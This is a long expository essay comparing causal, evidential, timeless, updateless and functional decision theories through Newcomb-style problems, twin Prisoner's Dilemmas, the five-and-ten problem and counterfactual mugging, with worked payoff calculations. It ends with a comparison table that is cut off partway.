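A causal reasoner assigns a probability p to the other player cooperating and keeps it the same whichever option she considers. Cooperating is worth 3p to her and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, so she defects whatever p is. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem in which each player's choice serves as a forecast of the other's.

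Suppose both players run the same computation and know it. A timeless reasoner compares her payoff of 3 if the computation outputs "cooperate" with her payoff of 1 if it outputs "defect", so she cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein point out that she need not care about the other player, since she cooperates only to get the higher of her two possible payoffs. They name Altair among those who had argued that identical agents should cooperate because their actions must match.

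Players are seldom so sure about each other. Suppose the other player runs the same computation with probability r, and otherwise is a stranger who cooperates half the time. The expected payoffs are

Cooperate: 3r + 1.5(1 − r) = 1.5 + 1.5r

Defect: r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r

Cooperating is better when r exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

| Chance that the other runs the same computation | Cooperate | Defect |
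|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 25% | 1.875 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

The threshold depends slightly on how often strangers cooperate. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains the player 2 when the other player runs the same computation, loses 2 against a stranger who cooperates, and loses 1 against a stranger who defects. If strangers cooperate with probability c, the threshold is (1 + c)/(3 + c), which rises from one third when strangers always defect to one half when they always cooperate.

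A player can't arrange to defect while her copy cooperates, because her decision is the output of the computation they share. A causal theorist can point out that she would gain from defecting alone. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who could rewrite one copy just before the game, leaving the other as it was, should make it defect, which would get the player 5. The programmer could make the copies differ because he stands outside the shared computation.

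They also describe a causal agent who can rewrite her own code. She will rewrite herself to cooperate if no one has copied her yet, but not afterward, just as she would commit to taking one box only if the forecast had not yet been made.

The dilemma between copies is in one respect a harder test than Newcomb's Problem. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw a separate variable for the rule that produces each choice. A causal reasoner who could choose her whole rule, rather than a single act, would take one box, because her rule causally affects the Predictor's forecast. She would still defect against her twin, because her rule doesn't affect her twin's, which is physically separate. She would cooperate only if she thought of her choice as settling what their shared source code does in both cases.

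### Players who profit from being different

A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* argued against the theory with a Prisoner's Dilemma. In it, a player gets 6 for defecting alone, 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating alone. You submit a program to play against timeless programs that know what you submitted. Each of them assigns equal probability to facing your program or another timeless program.

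If you submit a causal program, it will defect. A timeless program then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 if it cooperates. If it defects, the other timeless programs will too, and it will get 1. So it cooperates, and your causal program gets 6. If you submit a timeless program instead, everyone cooperates and yours gets 5. A timeless agent who wanted the highest payoff would therefore submit a causal program, and might turn herself into one if she had to play in person.

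Yudkowsky replied that the example falls outside the problems for which he had claimed success, because what the timeless programs do depends on how your program's decision is related to theirs as well as on which decision it makes. He also wondered whether the timeless programs might do better to defect whenever someone submits a causal program, so that nobody would have a reason to submit one. He couldn't say which side would then have to adapt to the other.

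The example shows that an agent can benefit when other agents' choices are linked to each other but not to hers. Yudkowsky suggested that members of a small group with correlated choices might sometimes defect when members of a large one would cooperate, because fewer others defect along with them. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to an r below 3/7. But an agent can't leave a large group just by deciding to reason differently, because others who reason as she does will try the same thing, and their choices will still be linked to hers.

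### What if a computation had a different output?

Suppose Andy's computation in fact outputs "one box". The claim that it outputs "both boxes" is then false in the same way as the claim that 678 × 987 is 669,168. To compare his options, he still has to ask what would follow if the output were "both boxes". Philosophers call such questions counterfactuals, and this one supposes something impossible.

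Yudkowsky thinks that reasoning from an impossible supposition is harmless as long as the reasoner doesn't know it is impossible. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could sensibly ask what would follow if it were false. Similarly, an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know which of her possible outputs is the real one. But a causal reasoner in Andy's place imagines taking one box while a faithful copy takes both, and can see at once that this is impossible because one computation can't have two outputs.

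A causal theorist could reasonably reply that she can imagine a stray particle hitting one of Andy's transistors at 8 a.m. and making him take one box. This is unlikely, but it involves no contradiction, because Andy would no longer be running the computation faithfully. Yudkowsky's imaginary causal theorist proposes a similar test, in which an outside force that the Predictor didn't foresee presses the button for one box. The player would then find the box empty, as the causal theorist expects.

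Yudkowsky proposes a different test. If a causal reasoner tries taking one box, once, out of curiosity, she will find a million dollars, although she had calculated that the box would be empty. A timeless reasoner who tries taking both boxes will get the thousand dollars she expected. He counts this in favor of his theory because scientists value predictions that people can check by experiment.

The Predictor foresees the curiosity in one test but not the push in the other, so each side has chosen the test that its own theory passes. Yudkowsky concedes that observation can't settle the dispute, because an agent sees only the consequences of the act she performs, and the theories differ about the acts she doesn't perform. His remaining argument is that an agent may as well imagine the unobservable consequences of those other acts in whatever way brings her the best results. The argument again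 relies on judging decisions by their outcomes, so a two-boxer who rejects that standard will not accept it.

Soares and Fallenstein looked for a mathematical account of such suppositions. They asked which laws of logic an algorithm would violate by giving an output that it doesn't give, and what would then happen to other algorithms. They examined a procedure for updateless decision theory, the alternative Wei Dai sketched, which also treats a choice as the output of an algorithm. Starting with the best payoff, the procedure searches for proofs of statements such as "if the algorithm chooses this, the payoff is that", and picks the first option for which it finds one.

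The search can give a wrong answer because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, a program might always choose Low, where High would pay 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. One can prove that the program never chooses Medium, and therefore also that "if it chooses Medium, the payoff is 3", because the first half of that statement is always false. The search may then name Medium as the best option, although High pays more.

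The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choice. If it could prove that it wouldn't pick some option, that proof would make the option look best, and the procedure would then pick it. So no such proof can exist if arithmetic is consistent. The method still fails where outcomes depend on chance or where no proof is available. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that nobody had a fully satisfactory account.

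### When do two processes run one computation?

Exact copies are easy to represent, but Yudkowsky also wants the theory to cover people who only reason alike. In the gum problem, Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman asks whether Norman should. If each replaces the name with "I", they are asking the same question. Yudkowsky suggests treating their shared reasoning as a single computation.

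Suppose the real Andy is in a room with green walls and the Predictor runs copies of him in rooms of every other color. No copy has exactly the same input as Andy. Yudkowsky expects their choices to match anyway, because a sensible person doesn't choose how many boxes to take based on the color of a wall. If 999 out of 1,000 copies take one box, the Predictor can be 99.9% confident that Andy will too.

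The friend's news and the green walls are both inputs, but only the news gives the agent a reason to choose differently. Any definition of "the same computation" would have to separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, and relevance depends on how the agent reasons. If Andy treated the green walls as a reason to take both boxes, they would be relevant. Yudkowsky gives examples but no general test for whether an input is relevant.

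Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty for programs. An opponent may run the agent's algorithm in a different programming language or in disguised code. Even a reliable way to spot exact copies would not be enough. They describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so the agent should cooperate. The calculation is simple because the example specifies how the opponent's act depends on the agent's. A real opponent might act on a rough impression of how the agent thinks, and nobody has a general rule for how far such an opponent's choice would vary with the agent's output.

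Yudkowsky acknowledged much of this. He called his arrow from a computation to an imperfect forecast somewhat ad hoc, and said that someone would have to find a better method if it led to absurd results. He also doubted that Pearl's diagrams, which suit chains of physical causes, suit relations between mathematical facts. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists further gaps, including how to handle computations that depend on one another and computations that reason about others without simulating them. In the theory's defense, Yudkowsky argued that causal theorists usually take it as given what would follow from each act, whereas he had at least begun to say how an agent could work it out.

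MacDermott and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn what she needs to know to follow functional decision theory, the successor to timeless decision theory. Their objection applies to any rule that intervenes on a computation. An evidential reasoner can observe similar agents and record what they choose and what they get. A causal reasoner can run an experiment, assigning acts to similar agents at random, as long as no predictor foresees the assignments. Nobody knows of an experiment that would show what happens when a piece of source code produces a different result everywhere at once. People can often imagine the answer, as with Andy and his copy, but MacDermott and colleagues say that agents who follow functional decision theory have no known way to learn it, "even in principle".

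They suggest that an evidential reasoner who chooses her whole decision rule in advance could probably replace the functional reasoner. She would need only observed frequencies, and in their examples she makes the same choices as the functional reasoner, including cooperating with her twin. They expect the two to disagree only in problems like the one about smoking and cancer, which some philosophers consider badly defined. Yudkowsky's gum problem is of this kind.

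## Not knowing one's own traits or one's own coming choice

In the chewing-gum problem, the agent doesn't know whether she carries the gene CGTA. A laboratory could tell her, and she would still have to choose. Because the gene doesn't depend on her choice, we can ask what it would be worth to learn whether she has it. She also doesn't know what she will decide, but nobody can tell her that in the same way, because she is still working it out. Before we ask what knowing her decision would be worth, we have to ask whether she could know it beforehand and still be choosing.

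### Newcomb's Soda

Newcomb's Soda, which Yudkowsky used to argue against the evidential rule, makes a hidden trait easy to study because experimenters assign it. The trait is an unconscious craving for chocolate or vanilla ice cream, caused by the soda each person drank in the blind test. As before, 90% of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda, and the agent cares only about the money.

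| | She drank the chocolate soda | She drank the vanilla soda |
|---|---|---|
| Eat chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Eat vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs match those in Newcomb's Problem, but here nobody has made a prediction. Suppose a friend offers to tell the agent which soda is hers.

A causal agent eats vanilla whatever she hears, because it pays $1,000 more after either soda, so the news is worth nothing to her. Her expected winnings still depend on how she forecasts her own choice. If she foresees eating vanilla and thinks the past record applies to people like her, she gives the chocolate soda a 10% probability and expects $101,000. If she thinks she would reason her way to vanilla after either soda, she leaves the probability at 50% and expects $501,000.

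A timeless agent also eats vanilla whether or not she hears the news. The soda may influence what people choose, but no arrow leads from the output of her computation to the soda. When she supposes that her computation outputs "vanilla", the probability that she drank the chocolate soda does not change, and she gains $1,000. Yudkowsky therefore calls eating vanilla "Gloria's decision", the one that pays best on a decision-determined problem. The problem is decision-determined because the experimenters assign the sodas at random, so the payoffs depend only on that draw and on what the agent chooses.

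An evidential agent who doesn't know which soda she drank eats chocolate. If a friend tells her which one it was, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so she eats vanilla. The value of this news to her depends on when the friend offers it.

Before she drinks, no craving can have affected her willingness to listen, and she has a 50% chance of getting each soda. She expects $501,000 if she listens. If she refuses and is sure she will then eat chocolate, she expects $500,000, so the news is worth $1,000 to her. If she thinks she will choose as past subjects did, half of whom ate chocolate, the news is worth only $500, because half the time she would have eaten vanilla anyway.

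After she drinks, the craving might also affect whether she listens to the news. If it doesn't, the news is still worth $1,000 to an agent who is sure she would otherwise eat chocolate. But suppose 90% of people who refuse the news drank the chocolate soda, while only 10% of people who accept it did. Then refusing is worth $900,000 to her and listening is worth $101,000, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to hear the news.

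| Value of hearing which soda | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Timeless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drinking | $0 | +$1,000 | $0 |
| When choosing, if listening is no sign of the soda | $0 | +$1,000 | $0 |
| When choosing, if listening is as strong a sign as the flavor | $0 | −$799,000 | $0 |

The evidential agent's figures depend on some doubt about herself. If she were certain that she would eat chocolate after either soda, eating it would be no evidence about which one she drank, and she would do better with vanilla. She prefers chocolate only if she thinks the soda may still influence her choice, but a slight influence is enough. Compared with eating vanilla, eating chocolate has to raise the probability that she drank the chocolate soda by just 0.1 percentage points to make up for the lost $1,000.

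Yudkowsky notices the same difficulty in the gum problem. If everyone followed the causal rule, they would all chew gum as soon as the second study appeared, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. He preserves the correlation by supposing that carriers and non-carriers reason differently.

He also describes an evidential agent, Elan, who can rewrite his own decision rule and judges rules only by their results. Before drinking, Elan would choose a rule that makes him eat vanilla ice cream. After drinking, he could take his wish to rewrite his rule as evidence that he drank the vanilla soda, and so decide against rewriting it. Similarly, a causal reasoner in Newcomb's Problem has a reason to change her rule before the forecast but not after it.

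A timeless agent can still need to know her own traits, despite the zeros in the table. Yudkowsky retells a problem by Matt Weiner in which your friend has fallen down a mineshaft and some people are robots without knowing it. Robots can jump in and lift him out with rockets in their heels, but a human would do better to look for a rope. All robots jump, and almost no humans do.

Suppose that one person in ten is a robot, that 1% of humans jump, and that fetching a rope saves the friend half the time. An evidential agent jumps, because about 92% of those who jump are robots. A causal agent still puts her chance of being a robot at 10%, so she fetches the rope. A timeless agent does the same if her output has no bearing on whether she is a robot. If either of these last two agents could learn whether she is a robot, the friend's chance of survival would rise from 50% to 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 ×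 50% = 55%. In the Soda, not knowing which soda she drank doesn't hurt her, because vanilla is the best choice either way.

### Noticing the craving

The tickle defence holds that an agent who notices her urge already has the evidence it provides. If the subjects in Newcomb's Soda could feel which craving they had, an evidential agent would therefore eat vanilla too. Yudkowsky blocks this reply by making the craving unconscious. Even with a noticeable craving, the defence would work only if the craving provided nearly all the evidence. If eating chocolate still raised her probability of the larger prize by more than 0.1 percentage points, she would eat chocolate.

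In Eells's extension of the defence, the agent treats her tentative decision as evidence and reconsiders. She then chooses vanilla even if she can't feel the craving. She first leans toward chocolate, so she raises the probability that she drank the chocolate soda to 90%. If the soda affects her only through that first inclination, her final choice gives her no further evidence about which soda she drank. Vanilla is then worth $901,000 and chocolate $900,000, so she switches to vanilla. If she counts this switch as evidence too, the probability may fall to 10%, but vanilla is still worth $1,000 more, so she stays with it.

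The same steps cost her money in Newcomb's Problem. She first leans toward taking one box and concludes that box B is full. Taking both then looks better by $1,000, so she switches. She now concludes that box B is empty, and taking both still looks better. The Predictor foresaw where her deliberation would end, so she gets $1,000. An evidential agent who couldn't observe her own inclinations would have taken one box and received $1,000,000. Observing them therefore gains an evidential agent $1,000 in the Soda but costs her $999,000 in Newcomb's Problem.

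Yudkowsky says that anyone who uses the tickle defence for the gum but not for the boxes needs to explain why. A possible reason, suggested by the two calculations, is that a soda or a gene can act through an early inclination, whereas the Predictor forecasts the final choice itself. Once an agent observes the inclination, her final choice may give no further evidence about the soda or gene, but no earlier inclination makes the Predictor's forecast irrelevant. She can draw this distinction only if she knows how the correlation arose, which is what a causal diagram adds to the statistics.

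### Evidential agents who would rather not look

Other philosophers have found cases in which evidential agents lose by learning, even when they have no hidden craving. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He calls his version of this principle Desire Reflection, and argues that standard evidential decision theory violates it while standard causal decision theory does not. The principle allows for foreseeable changes of taste, as a note in the published version makes clear.

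In his best-known example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and Mary must bet on one side before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor of both her bets and the games announces whether she will win or lose her bet.

Without the announcement, any expected utility maximiser would bet on the Yankees, for an expected gain of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. An evidential bettor who hears "you will win" compares winning $1 on the Yankees with winning $2 on the Red Sox. If she hears "you will lose", she compares losing $2 on the Yankees with losing $1 on the Red Sox. She bets on the Red Sox either way and loses an average of $0.70 a game. The announcement is therefore worth −$1.40 a game to her, and she can work this out in advance.

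An evidential theorist can answer that Mary is right to bet as she does once she has heard the announcement. Among bettors who hear that they will win, those who chose the Red Sox always make more. But nine times out of ten, people who bet on the Red Sox hear that they will lose, and Mary's calculation after the announcement leaves this out.

The causal bettor's success depends on how she forecasts her own bet. If she thinks she is equally likely to bet on either team, she still gives the Yankees a 90% chance after either announcement, and bets on them. But if she is already certain that she will bet on the Yankees, she will conclude from "you will lose" that the Red Sox will win, and will want to switch. With these payoffs, she bets on the Yankees after both announcements only if her earlier probability of betting on them was between 2/11 and 9/11. The example therefore favors a causal bettor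 who doesn't yet know what she will do. The published *No Regrets* finds both standard theories unsatisfactory and proposes a new one.

Bernhard Salow and Arif Ahmed draw a different conclusion in *Don't Look Now* (2019). They argue that Good's advice to look before choosing may be mistaken, and that a person should instead make her act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, looking is worthwhile only when it is a way of doing that. Mary's act doesn't depend on what she hears, because she bets on the Red Sox after either announcement. The same is true of an evidential agent in the Soda, who eats vanilla after hearing the news, whichever soda she drank, and of Wells's evidential player, who pays for the box whether the light is on or off.

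Their advice explains why these agents gain nothing from responding to the answer, but it doesn't explain every loss from learning. The causal reasoner whose friend reveals the order of moves makes her act depend on the answer, and she still loses because the Predictor responds to what she will do once she knows it. These evidential agents also differ from Ann in Neth's coin example, who fears that she will update badly. Mary expects to update correctly and follow her own rule, yet she still has reason to avoid hearing the answer.

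### Why a timeless agent leaves her output open

A timeless agent can compare her possible outputs only while she doesn't know which one she will produce. Yudkowsky allows her to guess, perhaps well, but she doesn't know her decision "as a logical fact" as long as she sees any chance that further thought will change it.

In Newcomb's Problem, suppose an agent proves, before comparing her options, that she will take one box. She infers that the Predictor has filled box B and treats this as fixed. Taking both boxes now seems to pay $1,001,000. If she acts on that figure, she takes both, and her proof was wrong. To avoid this, she has to recalculate the Predictor's forecast for each output she considers.

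*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a simpler example without a Predictor, the *five-and-ten problem*. A program that knows its own code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

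The program may take the five, even though this looks safe. Let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0".

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five and gets $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the ten.
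3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can check this reasoning, because it knows its own code.
4. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that a formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. The program therefore finds a proof of S, if it searches for long enough, and takes the five.

Every statement in the proof is true. But the statement about what the program would get by taking the ten is true only because the program doesn't take it. The program loses $5 by using that statement as if it described the ten's value.

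One repair adds a rule. Before comparing payoffs, the program looks for a proof that it will not take one of the bills. If it finds such a proof, it takes that bill at once. Contributors to Less Wrong called this "playing chicken with the universe". The program can easily prove that taking the ten pays $10, so a proof of S would let it prove that it doesn't take the ten, since it can't get both $10 and nothing. The rule would then make it take the ten, contradicting the proof. So if the program's logic is consistent and this first search runs long enough, no usable proof of S can exist, and the program avoids the mistake.

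The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein examined gets similar protection by trying the highest payoffs first. In both cases, the program can't prove beforehand which option it will reject. An outside observer may still be able to prove this by searching through longer proofs or by assuming that the program's logic is consistent. The Predictor can therefore know what the agent will decide while the agent must still treat the decision as open.

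The rule about proofs doesn't help an agent who reasons with probabilities. The evidential formula divides by the probability of the act, so it is undefined for an act that she is certain she won't perform. She could give every act a positive probability by occasionally choosing at random. But if she usually takes both boxes and the Predictor can't foresee her random choices, she will find box B empty whenever she randomly takes it alone. She would learn that taking only box B pays nothing, and she would go on taking both. Like the causal theorist's test, a random choice changes her act from outside her usual reasoning, so it doesn't show what would follow if she chose the same act by that reasoning.

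### Odds on one's own choice

Philosophers disputed whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own acts long before anyone wrote about the five-and-ten problem. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that a theory of decision should contain no such probabilities. Isaac Levi held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. If an agent is sure she will choose the best option and has worked out which one that is, she gives every other option a probability of zero. On Levi's view, an act she is certain not to perform is no longer an option for her, so she has nothing left to decide.

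Bets give another reason for doubt. Suppose someone doesn't care whether she drinks tea or coffee, and a friend sells a ticket that pays $10 if she drinks tea. She could pay $9.99 for it, drink tea and make a cent. She could do the same with a ticket for coffee. If the prices she would pay measured her probabilities, tea and coffee would each have a probability of nearly 1, although she will drink only one.

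Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), replies that this shows only that bets can measure belief badly. Other people can give odds on what someone will drink, and she can give odds on what she will drink next week. It would be odd if she lost all opinion on the matter when she started to think about it. Joyce also defends such probabilities, arguing that an agent's belief about what she will do can help make itself true, so she can be entitled to it without the kind of evidence an observer would need.

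Yudkowsky's third button shows why a causal agent needs to predict her own choice. In this version of Newcomb's Problem, the third button takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on a bet that returns $500 if box B is full. Suppose the Predictor has filled box B in 63 of 100 games. If she uses that record, she values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215 and presses the third button. The Predictor foresaw that she would take both boxes, so box B is empty and she leaves with $900. If she had known she would take both, she would have declined the bet and left with $1,000.

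Foreseeing her own choice is therefore worth $100 to her. She can't wait to update until after she chooses, because she makes the bet and takes the boxes with a single button press. An agent who followed Spohn's advice would need some other way to estimate the chance that box B is full. The bet looks worthwhile to her whenever she puts that chance above 20%. A timeless agent doesn't need the forecast, because she works out the contents of box B separately for each button and values the third button at $900.

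Levi is right that an agent can't settle a question she already regards as settled. But an agent who is nearly certain of an act can still reconsider it, and the causal agent with the third button gains from that near certainty. Her case also counts against treating ignorance of one's own decision as a benefit. A timeless agent has to leave her output open to compare her options by her method, but this brings her no payoff that an equally good reasoner would lose by knowing more. The program with the two bills loses $5 because it misinterprets its proof about the ten. A person who is certain that she will take the $10 bill can still correctly judge that the other one is worth $5. If the program had an equally reliable way to suppose an act that it knows it won't perform, it could prove its own choice first and still take the ten.

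## Seeing what a prediction has already settled

Yudkowsky criticizes causal decision theory because its followers would pay not to hear a true report. We can test his own theory the same way. The friend's news about the order of moves is an easy case for a timeless agent because it doesn't reveal what the Predictor has forecast. The case is harder when the agent sees the result of the forecast before she chooses.

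### Transparent boxes

Yudkowsky discusses a version of Newcomb's Problem from Gibbard and Harper in which both boxes are transparent. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box when she sees the money in it, and otherwise leaves it empty. An agent who finds box B full can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

An evidential reasoner who can see inside both boxes would take both, because her choice gives her no further evidence about what they contain. The Predictor knows this, so she finds box B empty and gets $1,000. If she wore a blindfold until she had chosen, she would face the ordinary Newcomb's Problem, take only box B and get $1,000,000. Seeing the contents is therefore worth −$999,000 to her, and she would pay any amount below $999,000 for the blindfold. A causal reasoner would pay nothing for it, because he takes both boxes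 and gets $1,000 whether or not he wears it.

The evidential reasoner's aversion to looking also lasts longer than the causal reasoner's aversion to her friend's news. When the Predictor moved early, the causal reasoner refused the news before the move but wanted it afterwards. The blindfolded evidential reasoner never wants to look, because looking would be a sign that the Predictor had foreseen it and left box B empty.

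Yudkowsky holds that an agent with any reflectively consistent theory would leave the extra thousand behind. Suppose that the Predictor errs 1% of the time. An agent who takes only box B when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

and an agent who always takes both can expect

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Before the forecast, an agent choosing between these ways of deciding would choose the one that leaves the thousand. The remaining question is whether an agent who follows Yudkowsky's own procedure would leave it too.

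### What a timeless agent does with what she sees

The answer depends on how she uses the sight of the money. She might treat it as a fixed fact and then set the computation node C:

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | box B is full, do C = a)

Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000, so she takes both. The Predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. Seeing what is in the box costs her $999,000, just as it costs the evidential reasoner, and Yudkowsky's objection to the causal rule also applies to his own rule.

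She might instead use p(x | do C = a) without conditioning on seeing the money, where C is the computation she carries out on seeing a full box. If C outputs "both boxes", the Predictor leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000. If C outputs "one box", she gets $1,000,000. So she takes one box and loses nothing by seeing the money.

Pearl's method for counterfactual questions offers a middle course. Suppose someone sees a wet sidewalk on a day without rain, while the sprinkler is running, and asks whether the sidewalk would be wet if the sprinkler were off. She keeps the facts that the sprinkler doesn't affect, such as the lack of rain, and turns the sprinkler off in her diagram. She then works out the state of the sidewalk again, instead of assuming it is wet because she saw it wet, and finds that it would be dry.

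A timeless agent can treat the money in the same way. The contents of box B depend on the forecast, which depends on C. When she supposes that C outputs "both boxes", she recalculates the contents and finds that the box would have been empty. So she takes only box B, even though she has used everything she saw that doesn't depend on her output.

Yudkowsky's texts fit this middle course best. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* conditions on the "rest of universe" but does not specify whether that includes a full box that depends on the agent's output. But in 2009 he claimed that his theory gave the right answer in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where the traveler decides whether to pay after seeing that she is home. An agent who held her rescue fixed would keep the money, so he must have meant her to recompute whatever depends on her computation.

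The same question arises in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's reply to a proposal by Gary Drescher. The reply begins with an agent who knows some facts, has a system for inferring others, and chooses the action that implies the set of facts she likes best. If she keeps "box B is full" among her facts whichever action she considers, she will take both boxes. To take only box B, she has to drop that fact when she considers taking both.

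### Counterfactual mugging

The middle course fails in *counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to Less Wrong, devised to show the need for a different approach. The Predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the Predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the Predictor pays her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid the $100 after tails. She knows all this. The coin has landed tails, and the Predictor asks for the money.

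An agent who always pays after tails can expect, before the flip,

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and an agent who refuses can expect nothing. But once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying only loses her $100. No arrow leads from her computation to the coin, so when she supposes a different output, Pearl's method keeps the coin at tails. A timeless agent who follows that method refuses.

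Suppose she could answer while the coin was still covered, by signing an order to pay $100 if it shows tails. Her signature and the forecast would depend on the same computation, so she would value signing at $4,950 and would sign. If somebody uncovers the coin first, she won't pay after tails, and the Predictor, which foresees this, won't pay her after heads. Seeing the coin is therefore worth −$4,950 to her, and she would pay up to $4,950 to keep it covered. A causal reasoner wouldn't sign the order, because it can't affect a forecast already made and costs her $50 on average. She would refuse to pay whether or not she saw the coin, so she has no reason to avoid seeing it.

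Yudkowsky recognised the difficulty before he wrote the paper. In his 2009 forum post on problems he couldn't solve, he described a version with $1,000 and $1,000,000. He thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer but admitted that he had no general theory that gave it. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, then act on that decision even though he did know, but he had no formal way to express this. In the discussion below *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he wrote that the problem was "not in the class of problems to which my TDT corresponds".

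He was conceding a limit to his theory, and he couldn't dismiss the problem as unfair, because the Predictor responds only to what the agent would decide. That makes the problem decision-determined by his own definition. Later in the same discussion, he thought he saw an argument that would require the rule Dai had proposed. An agent who expected to face such problems would want to behave as Dai's agent did, and nobody had a simpler procedure that produced that behavior. He told Dai that he might have solved one of the open problems.

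Someone can make a timeless agent pay by drawing her diagram so that it includes the unrealised heads case as something her output affects and she cares about. Nesov objected that the person drawing the diagram is then supplying the answer. An ordinary diagram of the coin and the question doesn't lead her to pay.

### Choosing a policy before observing

Dai's remedy was to stop updating. In updateless decision theory, an agent follows the *policy* that looked best before the agent observed anything. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make.

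*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a program with source code S that receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. For each possible output, the program works out what would happen in every world its utility function covers if S gave that output on X. These include worlds that contain another program logically equivalent to S. The program weights the worlds by their original probabilities, whatever X contains, and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

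An agent who never updates can still respond to experience, because in most problems her policy already provides for what she will learn. Dai gives the example of a program that predicts draws from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the program states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the color drawn. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the balls left. After one red ball, that is 4/9, the same answer that conditioning would give. The program can ignore worlds in which the first ball was white, because it never sees this history there and its answer makes no difference to its score in them.

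The weather bets work in the same way. Whatever the agent does after a forecast of rain has no effect on her payoffs after a forecast of dry weather. She can therefore find the best policy by picking the better bet for each forecast separately, which is also what she would do after conditioning. In counterfactual mugging, her payoff after heads depends on what she would do after tails:

| What she does after tails | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected |
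|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent compares the two totals, so she pays even when she can see that the coin landed tails. A later post on the forum, *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, describes her as giving up conditioning and maximising "the unconditional expected utility". It adds that she also takes one box in Newcomb's Problem and pays the driver after hitchhiking.

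Dai's first version chose a single output for the input received, and in 2010 he found a flaw in it. Suppose someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its number and picks A or B without talking to the other, and both get $10 if they pick differently. If each copy considers only what to output for its own number, they may reason the same way and both pick A. Copies that compare whole policies can both settle on "A for number 1, B for number 2" and get the money. Later versions of the theory therefore choose a whole policy.

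The updateless and timeless theories both treat a choice as the output of a computation, but they handle observations differently. Originally, they also differed in how to suppose that the computation has a particular output. Yudkowsky cuts arrows in a causal diagram. Dai's program assumes that its code is equivalent to a certain strategy and works out what follows, which Dai compared to the evidential rule. Yudkowsky described a way to combine the theories, in which the agent has a causal diagram for each possible world and never updates the weights it gives to those worlds.

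Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory takes over part of each theory. The agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, F, for the observation she has made, o:

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | do F(o) = a)

The formula keeps Yudkowsky's intervention, but o appears only as the input to the function, so the agent doesn't condition on having observed it. In the transparent-box problem, she asks what follows if her function returns "one box" when its input is the sight of a full box, so she leaves the thousand behind. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent compares whole policies, although the change makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

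### Why looking cannot hurt an agent who chooses a policy

Savage's point that a person is free to ignore an observation applies directly to an agent who chooses her whole policy in advance. Suppose that looking does not itself lower her utility, that she will carry out her policy, and that her surroundings respond only to that policy, meaning what she would do after each observation. Let V(a) be the expected utility of doing a without looking, and V(π) the expected utility of looking and following policy π.

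1. For every act a there is a policy of doing a whatever she sees. Call it πₐ.
2. Since her surroundings respond only to what she would do, looking and following πₐ brings her the same results as doing a without looking. So V(πₐ) = V(a).
3. The best of all her policies is at least as good as the best of those that ignore the observation:

max V(π) ≥ max V(πₐ) = max V(a)

Her best policy with the observation therefore does at least as well in expectation as her best policy without it. Unlike Good's proof, this one doesn't assume that the state of the world is independent of what she will do once she knows more. The result holds even if a Predictor fills or empties boxes according to her policy.

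The table gives the value to each kind of agent of seeing the money in box B or how the coin landed. The Predictor is assumed to make no errors and to know whether the agent will see this information.

| Agent | Transparent boxes | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $0 | $0 |
| Evidential | −$999,000 | −$4,950 |
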